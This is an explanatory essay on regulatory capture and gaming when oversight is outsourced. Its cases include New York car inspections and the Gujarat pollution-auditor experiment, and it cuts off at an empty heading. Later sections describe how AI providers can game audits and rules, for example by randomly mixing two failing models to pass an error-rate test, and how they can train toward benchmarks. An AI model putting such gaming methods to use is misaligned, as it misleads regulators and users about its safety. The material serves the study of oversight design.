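# Regulatory capture and gaming when oversight of high-risk industries is outsourced or run by targets

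## How oversight is contracted out and governed by targets

Governments write safety and pollution rules for dangerous industries, but the people who check that firms follow them often do not work for the government. A chemical plant may hire its own auditor, a ministry may buy inspections from a contractor, and an aircraft maker's engineers may approve their employer's work with the regulator's permission. Sometimes the regulator mostly monitors a number, such as a leakage rate or a waiting time, and rewards or punishes whoever is responsible for it. These arrangements can save public money and bring in people who understand the machinery better than officials do, but the person doing the checking, or the firm reporting the number, may gain from a favorable result. Here, *overseer* means anyone who does the checking, whether a public inspector, a contractor, a certifier or an auditor.

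### A garage that tests its own customers

Car inspection in New York State is a small, well-documented case of outsourced oversight. Every vehicle registered in the state must be inspected at least once every 12 months, and the New York State Department of Motor Vehicles (2017) licenses privately owned stations to do the inspections. A station must register as a repair shop before it may inspect vehicles for the public, under the state rules in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations*.

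Garages earn very little from emissions tests and make most of their money from repairs. When Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied the trade in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, New York State set the test price at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. They cite an estimate of over $2,200 a year for servicing and repairing a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, and gross margins on such work are about 50%. A driver whose car fails can take it to another garage, along with any future repair work. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year.

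So the state makes the rules, the garage applies them, and the car owner wants a certificate. Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017), in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, call these three parties the regulator, the intermediary and the target, and argue that the usual picture of regulation, with only a rule-maker and a rule-taker, leaves out the party in the middle. The people who breathe the exhaust have no part in the transaction at all. In New York the target is a motorist. In higher-risk industries it is usually a company, with more money and more at stake, but the same six questions describe the arrangement:

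1. Who writes the standard? In New York, public bodies do. The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) obliges many states to test emissions and lets each state decide how.
2. Who inspects? A mechanic, almost always on an hourly wage.
3. Who picks the inspector? The car owner, from among the licensed garages.
4. Who pays? The car owner again.
5. Who sees the findings? The owner sees them at once, and the state keeps a record of every test.
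6. Who can act on them? The garage issues the certificate or the rejection notice. The state can punish the garage: in 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, and these, along with consumer complaints, led it to revoke 66 inspection licences and suspend 109.

In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared audit schemes from organic food to nursing homes by asking, among other things, who selects and pays the auditor, how the auditor gets access and whether the public sees the result. In their view, an audit may be "functionally indistinguishable" from the firm auditing itself when the firm controls selection, payment, scope and access, and there is little follow-up.

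A bad answer to the first question can make the rest irrelevant, though questions three and four get most of the attention. *Informing Possible Futures for the use of Third-Party Audits in AI Regulations* (Faveri and Auld, 2023) describes an audit done before the Rana Plaza factory building in Bangladesh collapsed in 2013, killing 1,134 people. The auditor checked the facility against a business code of conduct that did not cover the building's structural soundness. Even a perfectly independent auditor applying that code would have had no duty to inspect the structure.

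### Four arrangements

Some companies and public bodies in New York run garages that test only their own fleets. Bennett and colleagues identified 442 of these, belonging to owners such as the utility Consolidated Edison and the New York City police. These garages have no customers to lose, but the tester and the vehicles have the same owner. In Britain, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency buys testing directly. Its *WP180 Emissions Testing Programme 2025-26* invites testing firms to compete for the contract.

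| Arrangement | What it is | Who picks and pays the overseer | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm-paid certifier | A private overseer that the checked firm chooses and pays | The firm | A New York garage testing a customer's car (the customer stands in for the firm) |
| Tendered inspection | Inspection that a public body buys from a contractor through competitive bidding | The public body | A laboratory that wins the British emissions-testing contract |
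| Delegated certification | The regulator lets the firm's own staff approve work on its behalf | The firm, with the regulator's permission | A power company's garage testing the company's vans |
| Performance target | A numerical result on which reward, penalty or reputation depends | Varies; the firm often reports its own figure | A bus operator that loses part of its fee if fewer than 90% of buses leave on time |

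Real schemes often combine these arrangements. Chile's transport ministry awards vehicle-inspection concessions by public tender, which fixes the price, but drivers pay for the inspection and, in towns with several stations, choose among them. In *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026) describe this as competition *for* the market followed by competition *in* the market. Question three therefore has two answers in Chile, and the second recreates the New York garage's problem. Any of these arrangements can also include targets, which a ministry can set for a factory, for the contractor who inspects it, or for its own inspectorate.

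### Why governments do it

Governments most commonly contract out oversight because they have too few inspectors. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, set out the case in *Agency Use of Third-Party Programs to Assess Regulatory Compliance* (2012). Agencies must oversee a growing number of firms and products, but their resources have not kept up. Private overseers can supply expertise, visit more often and reach factories in other countries, and the regulated firms usually pay them. Firms may also get their products to market sooner.

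McAllister, whose research ACUS had drawn on, describes in *Harnessing Private Regulation* (2014) how the Federal Communications Commission came to rely on private certification bodies when authorising telecommunications equipment. The Commission then oversaw more than four times as many authorisations a year as it had fifteen years earlier, with roughly the same seven to ten employees.

Rules also go out of date. McAllister repeats a common complaint that American rulemaking has become "ossified". An agency that needs years to amend a regulation can set the goal in law and leave the detailed test to a standards body that revises it more often. This is an advantage when technology changes quickly, although it may let the industry answer question one.

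Letting repair garages test cars is also convenient for owners. The mechanic who fixes a car can check the repair on the same analyser, so the owner does not have to travel back and forth between test centre and workshop. The US National Academies counted this among the merits of garage testing.

Public inspection can fail too. McAllister (2012) describes outbreaks of food poisoning in which regulators had not acted on information they had or should have had, and investigative reporting that found more than half of water polluters significantly out of compliance. Sometimes outsourced oversight replaces only the firm's own word. Manufacturers used to certify their own products for the Energy Star efficiency label, until a government audit showed how open the scheme was to fraud.

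The savings can be illusory, though. When the EPA considered outside verification for companies' greenhouse gas reports, a study it commissioned found that the agency would have to approve and train the verifiers, screen them for conflicts of interest, keep overseeing them, and probably write new software. The EPA decided against outside verification, partly because setting it up would have delayed the rule.

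McAllister advises agencies to keep full control where preventing a particular outcome is paramount, because relying on outsiders always reduces their control. ACUS is more permissive and asks for greater rigour and independence as the risk rises. Congress created outside-checking programmes for imported food, children's products and medical devices because it thought the agencies could not do enough testing or inspection themselves. Outsourcing is therefore used in some of the areas where McAllister thinks it is hardest to do well.

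### Capture

*Regulatory capture* is the steering of oversight towards the interests of the regulated firms and away from the public's. An overseer who misses a fault through poor training or overwork has not been captured. *Private regulatory capture via harmonization* (2019) notes that researchers have studied both how firms capture the intermediaries who check them and how intermediaries capture the regulator. An association of inspection garages that lobbied against undercover audits would be trying to capture the regulator.

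*Reappointment pressure* is an overseer's reason to please a client or host in order to be hired or admitted again, and it can work without anyone offering or requesting anything. Emissions testing seems to be an example. Bribery does happen, but undercover operations have found bribes to individual inspectors to be relatively rare. Bennett and colleagues also point out that when inspectors move to a new garage, their pass rates shift to match that garage's. This looks like garage policy, and it suggests that leniency comes from the garage's need for customers to return.

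Commercial dependence can make inspectors too strict as well as too lenient, depending on the details of the rules. The National Academies observed that a garage can also profit by failing a sound car and selling the repair. New York's rules limit this incentive because owners may have the car retested anywhere and can get a one-year waiver after spending $450 on repairs, even if it still fails.

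More subtly, overseers who have trained with a firm's engineers, visited the site for years and perhaps hope to work there may come to see its risks as the firm does. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits in which auditors were more lenient with sites they had inspected before. But auditors also learn where to look as they get to know a site, which is one reason the evidence on forcing them to rotate is mixed.

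Finally, even an overseer who is honest, well paid by someone else and new to the site may depend on the company being overseen for information. Raji and colleagues describe a study of how the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers monitored factories. Its author found that the audits had missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the documents and interviews beforehand.

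The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. Criminal penalties may deter bribes, but they won't change the judgment of an auditor who sincerely shares the client's view. Paying auditors from a central fund won't give them access to records the client withholds.

### Gaming

*Gaming* means improving a measured figure while the thing it is meant to measure stays the same or gets worse. It can happen even when the overseer has not been captured. For example, a bus operator can game a punctuality target even if a scrupulous official reads every report.

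The crudest way to meet a target is to falsify the data. The operator's clerks write down 8:00 for a bus that left at 8:07. The equivalent in emissions testing is clean scanning, in which the garage plugs the test computer into a healthy car of the same make and model and files the result under the customer's number plate. Bennett and colleagues mention a case in Atlanta in which 1,400 deficient vehicles passed this way in five months. Clean scanning involves both capture and gaming, because the garage responsible for checking the car falsifies the result for its customer.

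The operator can also move effort to whatever the target measures. If only departures count, drivers can leave on time and skip stops later, so the figures are accurate but passengers are worse off. Operators can also time their effort around inspections. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which patients in 205 English hospitals perceived the wards as cleaner during inspection periods. Volkswagen went much further, with software that made its diesel cars run clean in the official test and dirty on the road, so the test readings were genuine but useless as a guide to emissions outside the laboratory. In *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*, Smith interviews the operations researcher Sunil Chopra, who describes the company as having recognised a weakness in the monitoring and set out to exploit it.

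Holding performance back is harder to spot. Suppose the bus operator could reach 97% punctuality but expects next year's target to be based on this year's result. It has good reason to stop at 92%, collect its full fee and hold its spare capacity in reserve. Because it meets the target and reports accurate data, nobody sees the improvement it could have made.

Regulators also game targets. An inspectorate that must make 1,000 visits a year can meet the target by making short visits to the easiest sites.

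### What the evidence can establish

A garage that passes a polluting car files the same record as one that passes a clean car, so researchers have to study capture and gaming indirectly.

Economists use models to work out what a self-interested overseer would do under given rules, for instance whether a payment scheme leaves room for a side deal between a garage and a driver. The models can reveal a flaw in a scheme before anyone sets it up, but finding out how many people would exploit the flaw takes data.

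In an experiment, researchers assign the oversight arrangement at random. Raji and colleagues cite a two-year trial in which environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool than when the audited firm paid them. Judging accuracy in such a trial requires a *back-check*, a second, independent measurement of something an overseer has already reported on. Experiments provide the best evidence about cause, but their results come from particular firms in a particular place, and few regulators will let researchers assign inspectors at random.

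Statistical studies include far more tests (28 million in the New York records), but garages do not choose their locations at random and nobody knows what each car really emitted. Researchers have to find patterns that honest testing would not produce and then rule out innocent explanations. Results from one place also may not apply elsewhere. One more competitor barely changed pass rates in New York but changed them a good deal in Chile, where about half the markets had a single operator. It is also unclear what to compare the results with. When the National Academies reviewed emissions testing, they thought fraud was harder to police across many garages but knew of no recent comprehensive study showing that it was more common there.

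Official inquiries can obtain internal documents and question witnesses, so they often show who knew what, and when, in a way no dataset can. But an inquiry normally starts from a disaster, so its findings don't show how many similar arrangements ran for decades without one. Any judgment it makes about whether a public inspector would have caught the fault relies on hindsight alone.

Past reforms give a government the most direct evidence of what happens if it changes the rules. But governments tend to change the rules after a scandal, when budgets, press attention and the fear of exposure also rise. An unusually bad year is also likely to be followed by a better one whatever anybody does. A fall in accidents after a reform may therefore owe little to the reform.

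## What economic models predict

Economists first modelled capture as a problem of legislation, and only later modelled how a firm might win over its inspector. Both kinds of model matter here because a weak rule and a pliable inspector can leave a plant equally dangerous.

### Who gets the rules they want

Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". His explanation starts with the time and effort voters need to stay informed. Suppose a rule would bring ten manufacturers $10 million each and cost 50 million households $3 each. The households would lose $150 million in total and the manufacturers would gain only $100 million, but a household has little reason to study a $3 loss, while each manufacturer can sensibly spend millions on lobbyists and campaign contributions.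 Voters also choose representatives infrequently and on many issues at once, so a politician who favours the manufacturers risks very little.

Stigler argued that industries want the state to keep competitors out more than they want cash, because cash would attract new entrants to share it. He estimated that American quotas on imported oil cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, when the industry would have found $2.5 billion in cash equally attractive. He also studied state weight limits on trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking freight from the railways. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the railway, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, weight limits for ordinary four-wheel trucks were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where roads were better, and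 where rail journeys were longer, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Stigler also tested his theory on the licensing of occupations such as barbers and vets, with much weaker results.

Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, put the argument into algebra and found that the industry should never get everything it wants. In his model a regulator sets a price *p* to win the largest possible majority *M*. A higher price loses consumers' votes but raises the industry's profit *π*, which brings support of its own. The regulator does best where the two effects balance:

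(support gained per extra dollar of profit) × (extra profit per unit of price) = (support lost per unit of price)

Profit peaks at the price a monopolist would choose, so a small cut from that price costs the industry almost nothing and still pleases consumers. A vote-seeking regulator will therefore always make that cut. Peltzman expected regulation to shift towards producers in depressions and towards consumers in booms. If voters notice accidents, the same reasoning implies that safety officials will lean towards the industry in quiet years and away from it after a disaster.

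Stigler's claim now looks too absolute. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) warns against concluding that regulation is always worse than the problem it treats, and a critic writing for ProMarket complains that Stigler "overclaims". Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article that made the idea famous. Peltzman later took a milder view, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), accepting that a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still protect large firms. For example, proving that a new drug is safe and effective is expensive, and an established company can afford it more easily than a small one. By that reasoning, a large firm might welcome a strict certification scheme, so an industry's support for a rule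 is poor evidence that the rule is weak.

### The overseer in the middle

Stigler's account does not include an inspector. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, added one in a three-tier model where a principal hires a supervisor to watch an agent. Here, the principal is the public, the supervisor is the overseer, and the agent is the firm.

If nobody can make secret payments, the public only needs to pay the overseer a fixed fee, whatever the report contains. The overseer then gains nothing by lying, and the public can reward or penalise the firm as it would after seeing the plant for itself.

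Secret payments between inspectors and the people they inspect can defeat the purpose of inspection. In Tirole's example, an engineer samples a worker's output for faulty pieces, and the employer sees only that the pieces have arrived. The employer would like to pay less when the engineer finds more faults. But if the engineer and the worker can share whatever they get from the employer, they will report few faults and split the proceeds. The reports are then worthless, and the employer does better not to hire an engineer. The employer can improve matters by tying the engineer's pay to a sign of quality that can be observed later, such as customer returns.

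Firms rarely reward a helpful overseer with cash. Tirole mentions defence contractors who give jobs to the officials they have dealt with. The job is public, but the contractor can always claim to have hired the official for talent. Such bargains depend on trust, so he expected long relationships to make them easier. The firm knows how bad its plant is, so it can tell at once whether the overseer has kept the bargain, whereas the public may need years of reports to judge whose interests the overseer is serving.

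A simple inequality gives the condition under which hiding a violation does not pay. Let *G* be what the firm gains if the overseer hides it, and *k* the share of that gain that the firm can pass on in a form the overseer values. Let *w* be the overseer's extra reward for reporting the violation, *q* the chance that someone exposes a false report, and *F* the overseer's penalty if that happens. The firm cannot profitably buy silence when

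*w* + *qF* > *kG*.

A government can raise *w*, *q* or *F*, or it can lower *k* by banning gifts and job offers or by moving overseers between sites before trust develops. But larger fines for the firm raise *G*, and so raise the amount the firm will pay to avoid a bad report. A government that doubles its pollution fines but changes nothing for its auditors may get more false reports instead of cleaner plants. This is one reason Tirole expected organisations with corruptible supervisors to use weak incentives and rigid rules. A rule that leaves the inspector no discretion gives the firm little reason to offer a bribe, but it also prevents a good inspector from using judgment.

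Overseers can also take a payment to stop monitoring. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, distinguish this from a deal to misreport a finding. A deal to stop monitoring would be harder to investigate, because there is no true reading to compare with a false one.

### An auditor's arithmetic

An invented example shows how strong reappointment pressure can be, even without a secret deal.

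An auditor has good reason to believe that a factory exceeds its pollution limit. If she reports this, the factory has a 60% chance of replacing her. If it keeps her, she expects five more years of work at a profit of $2,000 a year, so an honest report has an expected cost of 0.6 × $10,000 = $6,000. Inventing a reading instead of taking one also saves her $500, so a false report gains her $6,500. If someone detects it, she loses $30,000 in fines and lost business. She is better off reporting honestly only if the probability of detection exceeds 6,500/30,000, or about 22%.

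If a third party assigns auditors to factories and ignores the factories' preferences, the $6,000 disappears, leaving only the $500 an auditor saves by staying at her desk. The threshold falls to 500/30,000, or about 1.7%.

| | Factory chooses the auditor | Third party assigns the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a false report | $6,500 | $500 |
| Detection rate needed if the penalty is $30,000 | 22% | 1.7% |
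| Detection rate needed if the penalty is $5,000 | Over 100%, so none is enough | 10% |
| Penalty needed if 5% of false reports come to light | $130,000 | $10,000 |

The third row matters for small audit firms. If a firm can go bankrupt and its owner can start another, the real penalty may be a few thousand dollars, however large the statutory penalty is. With a penalty that small, no amount of back-checking will make an auditor honest if the client chooses the auditor, although back-checking could still work if the auditor is assigned.

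The example leaves out conscience, which presumably keeps many auditors honest even when detection rates are well below these thresholds. It also leaves out bribery. If the factory would save $20,000 by avoiding a bad report and can offer the assigned auditor all of it, her gain from lying rises to $20,500 and the detection rate needed to deter her rises to 68%. Independent assignment removes the fear of losing a client, but someone still has to check for bribes. A trial with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India, changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, so it tests the package better than any single part.

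### Rewards for the part that can be measured

A government that wants more effort from an honest overseer might reward results. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, Holmström and Milgrom (1991) analyzed what happens when the government can measure only some of the work.

Take an inspector who makes visits, which her managers count, and follows up on what she finds, which they do not. Call her effort on these tasks *t*₁ and *t*₂. Her pay is a fixed salary plus a bonus of *α* for each unit of measured output, and *C*(*t*₁, *t*₂) is what the effort costs her in time and fatigue. She adds visits until the cost of one more equals the bonus. She does follow-up work only as far as she would without a reward, out of professional pride or because an idle day is dull. In symbols, with subscripts for marginal costs,

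*C*₁ = *α* and *C*₂ = 0.

Raising the bonus then changes her unrewarded effort by

d*t*₂/d*α* = −*C*₁₂ / (*C*₁₁*C*₂₂ − *C*₁₂²).

The denominator is positive under the usual assumption that effort becomes steadily more tiring, so the sign of the effect depends on *C*₁₂, which measures how much harder an extra visit makes follow-up work. If both tasks compete for the same hours, *C*₁₂ is positive and a larger bonus for visits reduces follow-up. If visits make follow-up easier, perhaps because she is already at the site with her instruments, *C*₁₂ is negative and the same bonus increases both, so the model does not imply that targets are harmful in general.

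It does give a formula for the best bonus:

*α* = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *rσ*²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the public of a little more effort on each task, *r* is the inspector's dislike of risk, and *σ*² is the amount of luck in the measured result. The denominator reduces the bonus when luck strongly affects the result. The numerator is the value of an extra hour of visits minus the value of the follow-up work it displaces. If an hour of visits is worth $10 to the public, an hour of follow-up is worth $30, and each extra hour of visits displaces 12 minutes of follow-up, the net value is $10 − $6 = $4, and a small bonus makes sense. If it displaces half an hour, the net value is −$5 and the managers should not reward visits at all.

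In an extreme case, the inspector does not care how she divides her time between visits and follow-up, and visits without follow-up are worthless. Even a small bonus for visits would then lead her to spend all her time on them. Holmström and Milgrom showed that a flat salary is best in this case, even if the inspector does not mind risk. An inspectorate on fixed pay may therefore look badly run to an outsider even though its managers have good reason not to reward only the part of the job they can count.

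### What the contract leaves out

Inspection put out to tender has a related weakness. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) compares a private contractor with a public employee when the contract cannot specify everything that matters. The paper applies the comparison to prisons, but the logic suits inspection just as well.

The contractor and the employee can both look for ways to cut costs and improve quality. The contractor owns the business, so he can adopt any saving the contract does not forbid, and he keeps all of it. For an improvement, he must negotiate a higher price with the government, which gets him about half the benefit. The employee needs her department's approval for either kind of change, and she gets a smaller share because the department could use much of her idea without her.

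Suppose shorter visits would save $300 per plant but cost the public $400 in missed faults. The contractor would shorten the visits because he receives the savings and doesn't bear the public's loss. The department would refuse because it counts both. Now suppose a better leak detector would cost $400 to develop and be worth $1,000 to the public. The contractor would develop it if he expected $500 from the negotiation, but a department employee who expected only $250 would not.

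The model predicts that contractors will be too eager to save money and public inspectorates too slow to try anything new. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny thought the case for private provision was strongest where innovation mattered a great deal and a contract or competition could prevent harmful savings. In safety inspection, innovation often matters, but harmful savings are often hard to prevent because a ministry can require one visit a year in a contract but will struggle to specify how thorough that visit must be.

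### Paying auditors to catch or to deter

A government could try to encourage thorough inspections by offering a reward for each violation found. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) tests this idea in a model of AI auditing and concludes that it fails.

In Bova et al.'s model, AI companies race to bring a product to market, and a company that skips safety work moves faster but risks a disaster. Every company must have an auditor. A good auditor detects unsafe work 60% of the time in the paper's main example, and a poor one never does. Good auditing costs more, and the government cannot tell good auditors from poor ones. It can pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch (an "Adversarial Incentive"), or pay every auditor and take the money back from any who let an unsafe company through (a "Vigilant Incentive"). Companies know how good their auditor is before they decide how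 careful to be.

The table gives an auditor's profit under the settings of Bova et al., with the extra cost of good auditing set at 1 and the government's payment at 1.2.

| How companies behave | Bounty: good auditor | Bounty: poor auditor | Refundable payment: good auditor | Refundable payment: poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
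| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row explains the result. A good auditor deters companies from breaking the rules, so she catches nobody, earns no bounty and cannot cover her costs. She then stops investing, and the companies go back to cutting corners. A larger bounty does not help, because she still would not earn it when companies were careful. The refundable payment rewards her for the violations she prevents. Mixing the schemes works poorly. The arrangement became unstable when 20% of the money went on bounties.

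The second row shows why the better scheme is still imperfect. Once companies are careful out of habit, a poor auditor keeps the full payment and does better than a good one. Auditors become complacent, some companies notice, and unsafe work returns for a while. In the bottom row, good auditors lose money under both schemes, so they give up on companies they cannot deter. Bova et al. see this as a merit because it stops auditors from slowing companies down when the risks are low. This is the main reason they prefer private auditors to direct government regulation, which reduced risk more in their model but held back too many harmless projects. Readers who think the risks are high will weigh that trade-off differently, and Bova et al. also found that over-regulation stops being an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough.

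Several assumptions carry a good deal of weight:

- The government discovers every unsafe company that an auditor misses. If it discovers only a fraction *d*, a poor auditor facing conditionally careful companies keeps 1.2 × (1 − *d*), and good auditing pays only when *d* exceeds about 83%. A payment of 5 instead of 1.2 would lower this to 20%.
- Companies do not pick their auditors for leniency. The model matches them, so reappointment pressure never arises. Bova et al. also say plainly that they do not model collusion.
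- There are 50 companies, which learn by copying more successful ones. With about ten companies, the payments had less effect.
- Auditors are willing to take part, even though missing one unsafe company could cost them their payment.

This is in some tension with the three-tier model, where a reward *w* for adverse reports helps stop an overseer from selling her silence, but the models address different problems. A bounty can persuade an overseer to report a violation she has already found, but it is a bad way to fund the search once violations become rare. It can also tempt her to invent violations, much as a New York garage can profit from failing a car that should pass. Bova et al. add that a reputation system can unintentionally become a bounty if auditors win future work by being known for catching violations. The choice between a bounty and a refundable payment would also arise in the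 regulatory markets that Hadfield and Clark have proposed, in which AI companies would buy oversight from licensed private bodies.

### Rules that resist gaming

Some rules have loopholes even when the overseer applying them is perfectly motivated. In *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) asked when a regulator who can observe only an AI system's behaviour can exclude every provider that breaks a rule without excluding any that comply. In their model, a provider pays an entry fee and receives a licence whose value depends on test results. The regulator wants rule-breakers to expect a loss, so that they stay away, and compliant providers to expect a profit.

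They proved that this is possible only if the set of failing behaviours is closed and convex, so that mixing two failing systems always produces another failing system. Many sensible-looking rules break this condition. For example, a rule might fail any medical AI with an error rate of 12% or more for either men or women. If one model errs on 2% of men and 18% of women, and another does the reverse, both fail. But a provider who sends each patient to one of them at random has an error rate of 10% for each sex and passes, without improving either model. The regulator could ban every result that such mixing might produce, but that would also exclude an honest provider whose single model has a 10% error rate for everyone. A rule about the average error rate across men and women would remove the loophole, but both lopsided models would then pass because their averages are 10%.

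Checklists are vulnerable for the same reason, since a provider that fails any one item fails the whole checklist. The theorem assumes that providers respond rationally to expected profit and know how their systems behave. It also applies to each provider alone, without the race that drives the results of Bova et al.

Keeping tests secret is another defence, since a company cannot easily train for a test it has not seen. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated six AI providers competing over 40 monthly rounds on 13 benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. Withholding the test content brought scores closer to user satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened the gap on a few. The simulated providers could still learn from their scores which abilities a hidden test rewarded. Dave and colleagues treat the simulation as a source of hypotheses.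 The gap between scores and satisfaction is partly built in, because they gave the benchmarks different priorities from the users.

### Predictions to test

The models disagree about remedies, but they make claims that data could contradict:

- Overseers chosen and paid by the firm will report fewer violations than back-checks find. The gap will shrink when someone else assigns them, even if their skills and workload stay the same.
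- Leniency will increase with the value of the client and the ease of switching to another overseer. A garage with no competitor should be stricter than one with five.
- Long relationships will produce more favourable reports. If familiarity mainly helps auditors find faults, the opposite should happen.
- A modest rate of back-checks will change the behaviour of assigned overseers much more than that of overseers who depend on the client.
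- Higher fines for firms, with no change in the checks on overseers, will increase false reporting.
- A strong target will improve the measured figure. Unmeasured work that competes for the same time or money will get worse, and work that complements the target will get better.
- Contractors will cut costs faster than public inspectorates, and the damage will appear in whatever the contract does not specify. They should also adopt new methods sooner.
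- Bounties will produce a burst of detections, followed by less investment in detection as firms adapt.
- Regulators will favour industry most when the public is not paying attention, and will become stricter after a disaster even if the underlying risk has not changed.

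## The Gujarat experiments on auditors and inspectors

Economists tested several of these predictions in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment that changed who hired, paid and checked the private auditors measuring factories' pollution. At the same time, the team ran a second experiment in which public inspectors visited more plants.

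### An audit for less than the cost of the tests

Gujarat had about 5% of India's population, 19% of its registered manufacturing output and three of its five most polluted rivers. The Gujarat Pollution Control Board regulated about 20,000 plants. In 1996, after several petitions about pollution, the state's High Court set up a scheme of yearly private audits for the plants most likely to pollute.

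Each plant hired and paid its own auditor. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took samples of wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the board. The court had foreseen conflicts of interest, so a team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and an audit firm could not keep the same client for more than three years in a row. The board recertified auditors every two years and could remove any who filed false reports.

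Almost nobody trusted the audit results. Auditors and plants told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees ($200 to $300). Plants that hired their own auditors during the experiment reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, although a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors cannot have been taking all the samples. The board gave the reports only a cursory review, and manufacturers cited this when they asked the High Court to abolish the scheme. The court refused and ordered the board not to let the data "collect dust in the archives", as TaxGuru reported.

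### Four changes at once

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them small or medium-sized textile factories. A random 233 came under new rules, and the other 240 went on hiring their own auditors. The new rules had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the tests and leave a small profit.
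3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks on a random 20% of the auditors' plant readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges did not audit plants of this class, so they were not competing for the work.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

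To score accuracy, the team subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading for each pollutant, divided by that pollutant's usual spread, and averaged the results. An auditor who matched the back-checks exactly scored zero. Unlike the bounty in Bova et al.'s model, the bonus did not depend on finding violations, so an auditor could earn it at a plant with no violations.

The researchers also used the back-checks to judge the auditors' reports. Near the end of the second year, they sent the same colleges to a sample of plants that still hired their own auditors, without warning the auditors or giving the board the results. Pollution varies from day to day, so a mismatch at one plant proves very little, but if auditors report honestly, the differences should go in both directions.

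### Readings just under the limit

Auditors hired by the plants reported that 93% of plants met the limit for suspended particles from boiler chimneys. They reported emissions between 75% and 100% of the limit at 73% of plants. The back-checks showed that 59% of plants exceeded the limit and only 19% were in that range.

Auditors' readings bunched below the limit but the back-checks did not, which suggests fraud. Bunching alone would not prove it, because plants might clean up just enough to comply, or a captured regulator might have set the limit where most of them could barely meet it. In either case, though, the back-checks would have bunched too. Auditors also reported fewer very clean readings than the back-checks found, which suggests that many of them wrote down whatever number was least likely to attract attention.

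The next table covers all the pollutants together. I​ts percentages follow from the regression estimates of Duflo and colleagues.

| Share of readings | Plant hires the auditor | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Within the limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 37% | 18% |
| Between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to back-checks | 10% | 9% |

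False reports of compliance therefore fell from about 29% of readings to about 5%. Some auditors still shaded their figures, as the third and fourth rows show.

Truthful reporting may account for part of the original gap between audit readings and back-checks. Plants knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters properly that day, so an accurate low reading would look false beside an unannounced back-check. But that would not explain why very clean readings were missing, and plants under the new rules also knew the audit dates and had more reason to run their filters properly for them.

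Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both sets of rules. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant it had been assigned than at a plant that had hired it, so the new rules did more than attract more honest auditors.

### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the team measured emissions at the plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules. Most of the improvement was in wastewater pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

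One standard measure of organic pollution in wastewater had a legal limit of 30 milligrams per litre. Plants whose wastewater received no further treatment averaged 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A fall of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, which would still leave the average plant far above the limit. This makes it less surprising that the share of readings within the limits rose by under three percentage points, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

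The dirtiest plants seem to have made nearly all the reductions, and they had the most to fear from an accurate report. The board threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in more than 70% of cases where its inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases where the plant was over the limit but no higher than 1.5 times it, so those plants could ignore an honest auditor with little risk.

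The evidence on emissions is weaker than the evidence on reporting. The 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 0.02 to 0.41 standard deviations, and a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. Roughly three plants in ten filed no audit in a given year under either set of rules, so better auditors could not have exposed them that year.

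The team tentatively put the extra costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but the benefits figure depends on uncertain estimates of the harm pollution does.

### Which change did the work

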